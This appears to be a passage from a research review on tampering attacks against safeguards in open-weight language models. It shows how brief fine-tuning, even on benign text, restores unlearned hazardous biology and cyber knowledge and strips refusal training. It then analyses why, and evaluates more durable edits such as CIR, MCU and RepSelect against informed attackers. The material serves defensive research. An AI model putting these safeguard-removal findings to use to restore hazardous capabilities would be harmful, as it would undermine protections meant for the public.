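Fine-tuning was especially effective among the tampering attacks. Against every method that left the model usable, it restored more than 30 percentage points.

Che and colleagues describe their fine-tuning attacks as taking at most 16 gradient steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings shows that four of the nine runs used 400 examples and 25 or 50 steps. The other five used 64 examples and between 1 and 16 steps. The figures in the table are the best over all attacks, so some of them may come from the longer runs.

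In one attack, Che and colleagues updated all the weights in a single gradient step, computed from 64 short passages. The passages came from WMDP's biology retain set, which consists of papers chosen for not being hazardous. WMDP accuracy still rose by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

A fine-tuning attack also takes far less computation than searching for a prompt. By Che and colleagues' count, the automated prompt search GCG ran text through the model 5,120 to 25,600 times and computed gradients 10 to 50 times, while a fine-tuning attack did each 1 to 16 times.

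Fine-tuning is a strong attack that takes little compute, and the results suggest that even a developer who never releases weights could use it to make a cautious estimate of how much an undiscovered prompt might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a proprietary prompt attack, which the co-authors who worked on the defences could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Nearly all the models are snapshots from eight training runs, so these are not 65 independent tests.

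### The same test on refusals

Che and colleagues trained the rerouted model in this comparison themselves, using biology papers, and measured whether it knew the answers to biology questions. The model that Zou and colleagues released was trained to stop complying with harmful requests. Fine-tuning could restore knowledge without restoring compliance, or the reverse.

Che and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These included the original, the public rerouted model, a model trained with LAT to refuse robustly, a TAR model trained for refusal, and one fine-tuned to comply with everything. StrongREJECT, an automated grader, rated how much each answer helped with a harmful request. The harmful fine-tuning runs were even smaller than those in the biology experiments, with 16 or 64 examples of compliance and at most 16 steps.

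Fine-tuning overcame the safety training of all eight safety-trained models, including the rerouted one. On each, the best of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. This was not true of the ninth model, which already complied. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns and was also among the most effective attacks on these models.

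Fine-tuning therefore undid the circuit breaker in both of its uses, restoring the knowledge in one experiment and the compliance in the other. Che and colleagues did not find clear evidence here that the success of tampering correlates with the success of their five prompt attacks, but nine models are too few to tell whether one predicts the other.

### Ten examples without the answers

Many of the fine-tuning runs by Che and colleagues used papers on hazardous subjects, which could have taught a model some of the answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) focused on data without those answers. They consider unlearning to have failed if someone can recover substantial accuracy either without changing the weights or by training on text with little or no information about the forgotten subject.

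The experiments compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. One was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. The researchers trained the other two, one using NPO with a retain term and the other using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of safety training that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For hazardous biology questions, the preferred answer was a refusal, so the comparison could test whether unlearning is any harder to undo than ordinary refusal training.

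Łucki and colleagues then fine-tuned the three models with LoRA on between 5 and 1,000 examples. These are the WMDP biology scores, in per cent, next to 64.4% for the original Zephyr:

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples reversed 92% of the drop caused by RMU, 80% of the drop from refusal training and 66% of the drop from NPO. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered fully. Fine-tuning on the ten examples changed MMLU scores by less than two points, so the models regained the knowledge with little or no loss of general ability.

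RMU was the weakest of the three against this attack, although it was designed to do more than refusal training does. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, a familiar weakness of safety training.

They see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO. That may be right, but NPO also reduced general ability more. Before fine-tuning, the NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU and the RMU model scored 57.1%. NPO may therefore owe part of its resistance to fine-tuning to having changed the model more. A fair comparison would need NPO and RMU models with the same general ability.

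The three models' training data also differed in form. The RMU model was trained on running text from biology papers, while the NPO and DPO models were trained on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from such papers. Training on the format of the test should make recovery easier, but the RMU model recovered more than the other two without it, so the format can't explain its weakness against fine-tuning.

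The retain-set text that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated is still biology, and is unrelated only to the test answers. The public RMU model was trained to keep its representations of Wikipedia text unchanged, but not those of ordinary biology papers. Some of these papers probably triggered the same distortion as the hazardous ones, so fine-tuning on them would repair it directly. A stricter test would fine-tune on text from no particular field.

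### General web text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used OpenWebText, a general collection of web pages. They applied RMU and LLMU, the method based on gradient ascent, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and chose versions that scored below 20% on the forgotten subject while keeping an MMLU score above 50%. Then they fine-tuned each model on OpenWebText for 1,000 steps. These are the WMDP biology scores:

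| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |

The unlearned models' scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because unanswered questions counted as wrong. The RMU version of Zephyr answered fewer than half the questions and got 39.1% of those right. The scores therefore depend partly on how often the models answered, and fine-tuning had to make them answer again as well as answer correctly.

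Fine-tuning restored both almost completely. Cybersecurity scores also rose, from 10.6% to 41.1% for Zephyr after RMU and from 6.0% to 46.8% for Llama, each within a percentage point of the original. In most cases, 100 of the 1,000 steps were enough for a full recovery.

Doshi and Stickland also tried a much broader forget set of Wikipedia articles on all branches of biology. Three of the four models regained their original accuracy on MMLU's biology subjects. The fourth, Zephyr after RMU, recovered to 59.9%, compared with 64.6% originally, which is the least complete recovery they report on any forget set.

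Fine-tuning on general web text took more steps to restore the hazardous knowledge than Che and colleagues needed with biology papers, which fits the idea that closely related text restores it faster. However, the two research groups trained different copies of the model with different settings, so the comparison is loose. It is more certain that a customer who fine-tunes an RMU model on ordinary text for an ordinary purpose may restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to.

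### Searching for the best attack on each model

If every model is attacked with the same fine-tuning settings, a defence can look strong only because those settings suit its model badly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) therefore searched for good settings separately for each model and attack. The benchmark's first version, from February 2026, covered nine kinds of tampering and 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

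Two of the nine use benign fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one without. Three fine-tune the model on harmful examples, one of them in a foreign language. Another three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a jailbreak prompt to the harmful examples so that the model learns to comply with it. The last optimises input embeddings without changing the weights.

Hossain and colleagues measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when an answer complies and is specific and convincing. For each pair of model and attack, they planned 40 trials with different settings. They reported the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This limit excludes models so damaged that they comply with every request but give useless answers. In a search without the limit, one defended model's MMLU-Pro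 score fell from about 40% to zero.

At least one attack on each of the 21 models reached a harmfulness score above 0.68 within that limit. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most effective, even though only 2% of its training examples were harmful in this version of the benchmark. Benign fine-tuning also tended to raise harmfulness. These scores, too, come from the worst of many settings, so they show what benign data can do to a model rather than what a typical customer would see.

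### How the representation-level defences fared

Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, using the weights released by each defence's developers. Two of the defences, circuit breaking by rerouting and Triplet, are representation-level methods. Triplet extends rerouting with a contrastive loss, so that training also controls how representations of harmful and harmless text lie relative to each other. The other three are LAT, TAR and ReFAT. ReFAT's training simulates an attack that deletes the model's internal signal for refusing.

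In the first version, Triplet looked like the most promising defence. Its average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was 0.25 lower than the undefended model's 0.77, and its MMLU-Pro score matched the undefended model's. But its worst result was only 0.01 better than the undefended model's, so an attacker who could try several methods and keep the best would have done almost as well against Triplet as against no defence.

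Triplet's average advantage also shrank under stronger attacks. Hossain and colleagues revised the benchmark to use 1,350 examples for each fine-tuning attack, up from 64 for the harmful LoRA attack in the first version. They also stopped diluting the jailbreak-tuning data with benign examples, since nobody inspects what an attacker does with downloaded weights. Triplet then averaged 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model, according to the smaller of the benchmark's two automated judges.

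Rerouting did no better at preserving refusals. After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused about 10% of harmful requests, and the models with rerouting, Triplet, LAT and ReFAT all refused between 9% and 13%, so the attacks removed almost all of the defences' effect on refusals. The harmfulness score also depends on the quality of the answers, which apparently explains Triplet's remaining advantage.

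Only TAR kept a substantial part of its refusals (38%), but the defense also reduced the model's general ability. In the first version, the TAR model scored about 16% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with 44% for the undefended model. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, but when a language model graded the answers by their content, the TAR model still scored well below the other defended models.

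*TamperBench* is evidence about behaviour, since its defended models are all designed to refuse harmful requests. None was trained with RMU or ELM to forget a subject. For those methods, the comparison by Che and colleagues and the two Zephyr experiments provide more direct evidence.

All these experiments also compare a model before and after an attack, so they give little information about how quickly the safeguard failed. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, monitors safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure, the tamper resistance integral. If the realistic aim is to make removing a safeguard laborious, tracking a model throughout fine-tuning is more useful than testing it only at the end, because two defences that both eventually fail may differ greatly in how long they last.

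### Small and old models

Nearly all the evidence on representation-level methods comes from two models, Zephyr-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024). Che and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 are much larger and have had far more safety training.

The results in *TamperBench* give no sign that size protects a model from tampering, at least up to 8 billion parameters. After malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one 0.84. Their refusal rates were similarly low, at 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were of lower quality, which would not protect a more capable model.

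Earlier experiments on larger models, both from 2023, also undid safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, and Simon Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Those models had ordinary refusal training rather than circuit breakers. The results make it likely that fine-tuning would also defeat a circuit breaker in a large model, but they don't show how many steps it would take.

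Safety training had opposite effects in two model families. Among 8-billion-parameter models, the post-trained Qwen3 was less harmful after tampering than its base version, averaging 0.74 compared with 0.83. The instruction-tuned Llama-3 was more harmful than its base version, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.70. A result for Llama-3 is therefore weak evidence of how much a different model would resist tampering.

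### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Most of the figures for recovered knowledge are WMDP scores, and Feng and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model may pick the right answer letters without recovering the wording of the answers. A developer who cites a low WMDP score as evidence that a model is safe can't dismiss a higher score after fine-tuning. But a rise from 26% to 66% doesn't show that the model has regained the same share of its usefulness to an attacker.

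Che and colleagues could partly check this because the UK AI Security Institute also tested their models on its own evaluation of dual-use biology. Across the models, scores on WMDP and the institute's test had a correlation of 0.64, so WMDP captures some, but far from all, of what the other test measures. After Che and colleagues accounted for this correlation, most tampering results on WMDP gave little further information about scores on the institute's test. They conclude that tampering can reveal weaknesses to other attacks but not necessarily on other tasks.

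The experiments on refusal avoid the multiple-choice problem because a judge scores what the model writes, but an automated judge can score a confident wrong answer as correct. Hossain and colleagues compared their measure, the StrongREJECT score, with others over 48 combinations of model and attack. Changes in the score had a rank correlation of 0.71 with changes on JailbreakBench, a separate set of harmful requests, so the finding that tampering restores compliance does not depend on one set of prompts.

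### Teaching or restoring

When the fine-tuning text is itself hazardous, the model may have newly learned some of the seemingly recovered knowledge from that text. This applies to the forget-set runs by Che and colleagues and by Łucki and colleagues, and it could have raised some of the figures for the best tampering attack.

New learning is a poor explanation for the gains from fine-tuning on retain-set text. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions, so the gain of more than 25 points after a single step means over 300 more correct answers. The model would have had to learn about five answers from each of the 64 passages in one update, even though the passages came from papers chosen for not being hazardous. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned gained 31.7 points, which is about 400 questions, or 40 for each of the ten fine-tuning examples.

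General practice at taking tests does not explain the gains either. The RMU model in that experiment was trained on running text, not questions, and the original Llama gained only one point from the same attacks that added 31 or more points to its usable unlearned versions.

These experiments lack a control model that never learned hazardous biology. The held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's test reduce the need for one, and Kyle O'Brien and colleagues later trained suitable control models by filtering the pretraining text.

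The same question arises for refusals, since a few dozen examples of compliance teach a model to comply. Harmless text contains no such examples, yet the Llama-3-8B models in the first version of *TamperBench* had average harmfulness scores between 0.41 and 0.62 after benign fine-tuning.

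## Why a few training steps are enough, and edits designed to last longer

One training step on 64 passages undid much of the unlearning in most of the models that Che and colleagues tested. Unlearning that reverses so quickly must have changed something the model uses for a great deal of text. Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly changes a few directions in the model's activations that many texts share, and that fine-tuning restores those directions first. Researchers have used this idea to design edits that last longer, and the results also test the explanation.

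### Shared directions and narrow ones

The first *principal component* of a set of vectors is the direction in which they vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For example, four tokens might have activations of (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) after subtracting the average. The first component is horizontal, with a variance of 100, and the second is vertical, with a variance of 1. The horizontal direction accounts for 99% of the total variance, but only the vertical one distinguishes (10, 1) from (10, −1).

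Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, computed the components of the activations entering an MLP at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that state hazardous biology facts. They then measured how much ordinary biology text varies along the same directions:

| Components, by rank | Share of variance in hazardous sentences | Share of variance in ordinary biology text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
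| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

Each of the top ten directions in the MLP inputs accounts for about 0.45% of the variance on ordinary biology text, and each of the last hundred for about 0.036%. An edit confined to the low-variance directions should therefore affect how the model processes ordinary text very little. Xiao and colleagues found an even steeper drop in MLP outputs, where a few components account for most of the variance.

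Sondej and colleagues also describe the low-variance directions as specific to the forget set. The last column of the table is evidence for the opposite, since the top directions matter most to hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Their better evidence is the text that the directions correspond to. In Llama-3.2-3B, high-variance directions correspond to words such as *virus* and *outbreaks*, and in the first layer also to *the* and *a*. The sentences that most strongly activate one low-variance direction are about narrower topics, such as a grass that helps to spread a maize virus. But a direction of the same rank in Qwen3-8B responds to the statement that the whooping-cough pathogen is a bacterium, which is not very specialised. It is safer to say that neither kind of text uses the low-variance directions much.

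An example from Sondej and Yang shows why unlearning a fact affects shared directions at all. For one token, a training step of size η changes a weight matrix by −η g aᵀ, where a is the activation entering the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. This changes the matrix's output for another activation a′ by

$$-\eta\,g\,(a\cdot a')$$

The side effect on another fact therefore depends on how similar the two activations are. Suppose the activation is (2, 1, 0) for "The capital of France is" and (2, 0, 1) for "The capital of Spain is", where the first number stands for everything the two sentences share. Their dot product is 4, and the dot product of the France activation with itself is 5, so the step changes the output for Spain 80% as much as it changes the output for France.

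In Llama-3.2-1B, Sondej and Yang found a cosine similarity of 84% between the real updates for these two facts. This compares the directions of two gradients and does not measure forgetting after a full unlearning run. The similarity was only 7% to 10% with statements such as "Salt contains sodium". It was 54% with the French fact in German but 4% with the same fact in Portuguese, so it depended heavily on wording as well as meaning.

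*Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports a similar pattern in how forgotten answers return. Fine-tuning restored them when the text had the same format but was about different people or things, and did not when the text was about the same people or things in a different format. Earlier work had concluded that a shared topic matters most. Both findings are consistent with shared directions, because these can encode a sentence's form as well as its subject.

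### What unlearning changes and fine-tuning restores

Xiao and colleagues tracked each component of Llama-3.1-8B's activations through unlearning and then fine-tuning. They used Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning on 80% of the unlearned facts and testing on the other 20%. They calculated each component's share of the total change during unlearning and its recovery, the fraction of its own change that fine-tuning reversed. If unlearning moves a component from 10 to 2 and fine-tuning brings it back to 9, its recovery is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%.

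Gradient ascent mostly changed the leading components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The smaller changes in the low-variance components were more likely to survive. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and MLP breaking, and when LoRA adapters replaced full fine-tuning.

Two theorems aim to explain these observations. Write h_o for a representation in the original model, h_u for the same representation after unlearning, v_k for the k-th component and σ_k² for its variance. The first theorem states that the average squared change along a component is proportional to that component's variance, apart from a small noise term τ²:

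$$\mathbb{E}\left[\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle^2\right]\;\propto\;\sigma_k^2+O(\tau^2)$$

The second gives the fraction recovered after T steps of fine-tuning, where c is a positive constant:

$$\text{Recovery}_k\;\approx\;1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Suppose cT is 0.03. Along a direction with a variance of 100, recovery is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. Along a direction with a variance of 1, it is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁰³, or about 3%. An attacker would need 100 times as many steps to reach 95% along the second direction. For an attack that originally took 16 steps, that means 1,600 steps, which would still be practical because Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes.

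For both theorems, Xiao and colleagues make a *linearising assumption* that the weights move so little that representations change in proportion to the weight changes, at rates fixed by the original model. They also assume that a training step on one text shifts the representations of every other text by about the same amount. Such a uniform shift occurs only in an idealised, infinitely wide network, and assuming it removes the differences between texts that made training on France affect Spain more than it affected salt. The second theorem also requires the attacker's text to share its high-variance directions with the forget set.

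A single linear layer gives the same exponential without the assumption about other texts. Let the layer compute Wa, let D be the difference between its current weights and the original ones, and suppose fine-tuning minimises the squared difference between its output and the original output. With constants absorbed into the step size η, each step replaces D by D − ηDA, where A is the average of aaᵀ over the attacker's text. Along a component of those activations, this becomes

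$$D\,v_k\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta\,\sigma_k^2)\,D\,v_k$$

In this version, σ_k² is the variance of the layer's inputs, and the fraction of the weight change that remains after T steps is (1 − ησ_k²)ᵀ, or approximately e^(−ησ_k²T). This is still a simplification, because a real attacker's loss does not pull the model straight back to its original weights.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that low-variance directions would not recover even with unlimited training, because gradients from different texts conflict in those directions and average out. They give the signal-to-noise ratio as √(Bρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the part of a direction's variance that related texts share and B is the number of examples in a batch. With ρ at 0.01, the ratio is 0.4 for a batch of 16 but 4 for a batch of 1,600. An attacker with enough related text could therefore make up for the weak signal unless ρ is exactly zero.

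### Where the weight changes fall

If the explanation is right, unlearning and fine-tuning should change a weight matrix along the same input directions. Sondej and colleagues tested this by taking the change in a matrix, ΔW, and measuring how much of its squared size lay in the top 50 components of the forget text:

$$\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,V_{50}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\,V_{400}\rVert_F^2}$$

V₅₀ and V₄₀₀ contain the top 50 and top 400 components, so an update spread evenly over the 400 would score 12.5%. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a fine-tuning attacker's update scored 34%, and four unlearning methods scored between 33% and 41%. RepSelect, the method Sondej and colleagues propose, scored about 6%. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker and the four methods scored between 50% and 62%, and RepSelect scored about 4%.

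RepSelect's low score shows only that the method does what it was designed to do. The figures for the other methods are more informative, but two-thirds of the attacker's measured update in Llama still lay outside the top 50 directions. All four methods compared work on the model's output, so the measurement does not cover RMU or rerouting. Xiao and colleagues did, however, see a similar concentration in the activations of RMU models.

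Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about individual weights in *Distance Is Not Enough*. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation of its input, so training on text that leaves this input at zero cannot change the weight. Unlearning should therefore survive fine-tuning on retain text if it changes weights that are used by forget text but not by retain text. Chen and colleagues scored unlearned models by how closely their weight changes fit this pattern. Across 30 models, those with higher scores tended to recover less of the forgotten material during fine-tuning (rank correlation −0.78). The total distance the weights had moved was a weaker predictor (correlation −0.36).

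The argument should weaken when the attacker also has forget text, which activates the same inputs. An RMU version of Llama-3.2-3B was trained to forget TOFU's invented authors. After unlearning, it scored 0.054 on a measure of how readily it could reproduce the forgotten answers. The score rose to 0.123 after fine-tuning on retain text and to 0.755 after fine-tuning on both retain and forget text. But fine-tuning on forget text alone raised it only to 0.139, which this argument doesn't explain.

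Chen and colleagues also used the principle to build a method that sets the chosen weights to zero. On Qwen2.5-14B, it lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and accuracy was 41.7% after fine-tuning on retain text. Fine-tuning raised an RMU model's accuracy from 47.9% back up to 55.2%. The zeroing edit lasted, but it removed only part of the knowledge and cut the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

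A study unrelated to attacks on unlearning supports the idea that facts occupy less widely used directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) ranked directions in the weights of OLMo-2 7B by *curvature*, which is how sharply the average loss over many texts rises when the weights move in that direction. Directions that many texts depend on have high average curvature. Removing the low-curvature directions made the model recite much less memorised text and also made it worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage held up.

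This is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove facts from the low-curvature directions that fine-tuning rarely changes. However, harmless facts depend on the same directions, so a crude edit could damage them too.

### Three ways to avoid the shared directions

**Collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR)**, the method of Sondej and Yang, filters the vectors that make up each weight update. Before multiplying g by aᵀ, it removes from the activation a its part along the average activation and along the top 24 principal components. It does the same to the output gradient g with the average gradient and the top 36 components. For a single unit-length direction v, the operation is

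$$a' = a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

In the example of the two capitals, the shared direction is (1, 0, 0). Removing it turns (2, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with the Spanish activation (2, 0, 1) is zero. The update can then lower the model's confidence about Paris without affecting Madrid. CIR recomputes the components after every pass through the forget set because they shift as the model changes. CIR works with any unlearning loss, and Sondej and Yang usually combine it with their own MLP-breaking loss.

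The first attempt blocked individual weights that seemed to affect other facts. The unwanted effect on Spain's capital was still 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact. Blocking whole rows and columns reduced this to 5%, because the unwanted changes run along rows and columns of the matrix. Projection goes further because one number in an activation can help encode several things at once.

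**Minor component unlearning (MCU)** changes the loss instead of the update. Xiao and colleagues compute the average activation and the top components once, from the original model's activations on forget text. They define an operation P that removes these K directions from a representation, then apply the unlearning loss to what remains. The RMU loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\sum_t\lVert P(h(t))-c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

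where u is RMU's random vector and c its length. For MLP breaking, they apply P to both the current output and the original one before taking the dot product. If the removed direction is horizontal, the loss sees (10, 1) only as (0, 1), so training gains nothing by changing the 10. Xiao and colleagues removed 32 directions for cybersecurity and 8 for biology.

**RepSelect** starts by bringing out the behaviour it is meant to remove. It trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set, because a model that isn't currently showing a harmful tendency may give gradients that target something else. With the adapter active, it adds up the weight gradients over the whole forget set, without applying them. It then finds the main directions of the summed gradient and shrinks the gradient along each of them:

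$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Here λ_i is the strength of direction v_i (a singular value of the summed gradient), λ_min is the smallest of the k strengths, and k is normally 512. The filter keeps all of the component along the weakest direction, but only 2% of the component along a direction 50 times as strong. RepSelect filters both the input and output sides of the matrix this way, applies the result as a single update and discards the adapter.

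One update worked about as well as many. Longer runs produced more suppression before an attack but left less after it, which suggests that the later steps made more fragile changes. Sondej and colleagues now recommend taking the directions from the gradient on retain text and dividing by the squares of their strengths, but their main results use the earlier version.

### How much comes back

Xiao and colleagues compared CIR and MCU on Llama-3.1-8B. "After" in the table means after fine-tuning on the other facts. All figures are percentages:

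| Method | MMLU, cybersecurity runs | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, after | MMLU, biology runs | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 (not unlearned) | – | 65.1 | 64.0 (not fine-tuned) |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 63.5 | 39.5 |
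| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.3 | 57.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 26.4 |

The best combination kept nearly all of the model's general ability. It ended with 20% of the original model's margin above chance on cybersecurity and about 4% on biology, compared with 91% and 64% for RMU. These are large improvements, but the test sets are small. Xiao and colleagues tested on a fifth of their 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, or about 41 and 29, so each cybersecurity question is worth up to 2.4 points.

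Some of the remaining margin may come from guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions on which fine-tuning had raised a CIR model's accuracy, but in only 14% of the others.

CIR also improves circuit breaking. In a search for the best layers, Sondej and Yang applied the rerouting loss to layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing the model's loss on Wikipedia text to rise by 0.5%. After fine-tuning, accuracy on cybersecurity questions was 57.2% with rerouting alone, 43.7% with CIR added, and 37.4% with MLP breaking in place of rerouting. These runs had no retain training, which circuit breakers normally depend on. But even in the main comparison, which included retain training, the circuit-breaking baseline left accuracy after fine-tuning almost unchanged from the original model's.

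*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied the same modest relearning attack to 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. RMU regained an average of 27 points of accuracy across biology and cybersecurity, and Adaptive RMU regained 30. Some other versions regained little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

Sondej and colleagues dealt with this by setting the same limit for every method on how far the model's predictions for Wikipedia text could move from the original model's. Their main measure for RepSelect is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token in the correct answer, so it isn't comparable with multiple-choice accuracy. After fine-tuning on related facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of held-out biology answers an average probability of 3.8% if it had first been through RepSelect, compared with 14.8% for NPO and 16.8%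 for no unlearning. RepSelect lowered the MMLU score only from 64.0% to 63.8%.

NPO left the probability at 13.7% before the attack, which means much of RepSelect's advantage at this limit comes from making the model forget more for the same disturbance. With a limit thirty times looser, the probability after fine-tuning was still above 11% for every other method. It was 0.5% for RepSelect, but at that limit RepSelect seriously damaged the model's general ability.

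The gap was smaller when the models wrote their own answers. Sondej and colleagues asked each model the held-out biology questions and measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in its reply. After fine-tuning, the overlap was 28.3% without unlearning, 25.2% with NPO and 16.9% with RepSelect. Some words would match by chance, so these percentages don't directly measure knowledge.

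RepSelect was less successful at removing tendencies. It lowered the per-token probability of harmful replies about animal abuse from 0.156 to 0.128, but a fine-tuning attack then raised it to 0.178, higher than in the original model. Sondej and colleagues point out that even a 13% reduction per token makes a particular 50-token answer about a thousand times less likely, though a user who wants a harmful answer rarely needs one exact wording.

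### Attackers who know the method

A defence that relies on which directions fine-tuning usually changes might fail against an attacker who targets other directions. Sondej and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker RepSelect's filter, so that each fine-tuning step concentrated on the low-variance directions the defence had changed. On hazardous biology, this raised Llama's average answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, less than the 3.3% reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

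Another attack removed the 512 strongest directions from the fine-tuning gradient and trained only in the remaining directions. Across three step sizes, the highest probability was 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning in the same tests. Larger steps recovered no more, and the largest destroyed the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text or Wikipedia raised the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points, as did rounding the weights to fewer bits.

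These results fit the argument that the low-variance directions are of little use to an attacker. An attacker can focus training on them, but the gradients there still come from other facts, which may contain almost no information about the missing ones. Both attacks restrict fine-tuning, though, so their failure doesn't rule out an attack that adds something to it. Sondej and colleagues ask other researchers to design more attacks.

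They also prove a bound on how much of an attacker's update can reach the directions RepSelect edits. The bound assumes that the update has the same main directions as the forget-set gradient, which is reasonable for an ordinary attacker but not for one who chooses the directions deliberately. The experiments are therefore better evidence about informed attackers than the proof is.

In a different attack, Xiao and colleagues trained their unlearned models to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on the attacker's share of the forget set. Afterward, accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts was 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 35.8% for the one unlearned with MLP breaking and CIR, and 28.7% when MCU was added. This is a stress test rather than a likely attack, because an attacker with the original model would have no reason to repair the unlearned one. It wasn't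 clearly stronger than ordinary fine-tuning, which had brought the MCU model to 31.6%.

### Does the explanation hold?

MCU applies the theory most directly, since it excludes the high-variance directions from the loss. Adding MCU alone to RMU lowered accuracy after fine-tuning only from 54.6% to 53.9% on cybersecurity and from 49.8% to 48.7% on biology, but from 64.3% to 54.9% on Deeb and Roger's set of historical dates. With MLP breaking on cybersecurity, MCU alone lowered the score by 3.8 points, CIR alone by 18.6, and the two together by 24.2.

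If changes along high-variance directions of the representation were the main cause of fragility, MCU alone should have helped more. The results for CIR also count against this explanation, because Xiao and colleagues found that models trained with it still changed mostly in their high-variance components yet relearned much less. The directions in which a representation changes therefore poorly predict how durable the unlearning is.

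A better candidate comes from the linear layer, where recovery speed depends on which input directions the changed weights respond to. MCU filters the gradient coming back from the loss, but the weight update still multiplies that gradient by the full incoming activation, including the part shared with other text. Training on almost any text can then activate the changed weights and repair them. CIR and RepSelect also filter the incoming activation.

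RepSelect's ablations fit this interpretation. When Sondej and colleagues used retain text to find the directions to remove, filtering only the output gradients barely helped. Filtering both sides with the stronger filter did better than filtering either side alone in 14 of 15 combinations of model and data set. Sondej and Yang likewise found that removing the first few activation components was crucial to CIR. Xiao and colleagues offer a similar explanation of CIR, that it moves weight changes into low-curvature directions, where fine-tuning reverses them slowly.

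High-variance directions still seem to matter when CIR is used. Xiao and colleagues found that cybersecurity accuracy after fine-tuning was 37.2% with CIR alone. Also removing the top 32 directions from the loss lowered it to 31.6%, while removing 32 from the middle of the ranking gave 36.9% and removing 32 at random gave 37.6%. Only removing the top directions made a difference, and it amounted to just two or three questions.

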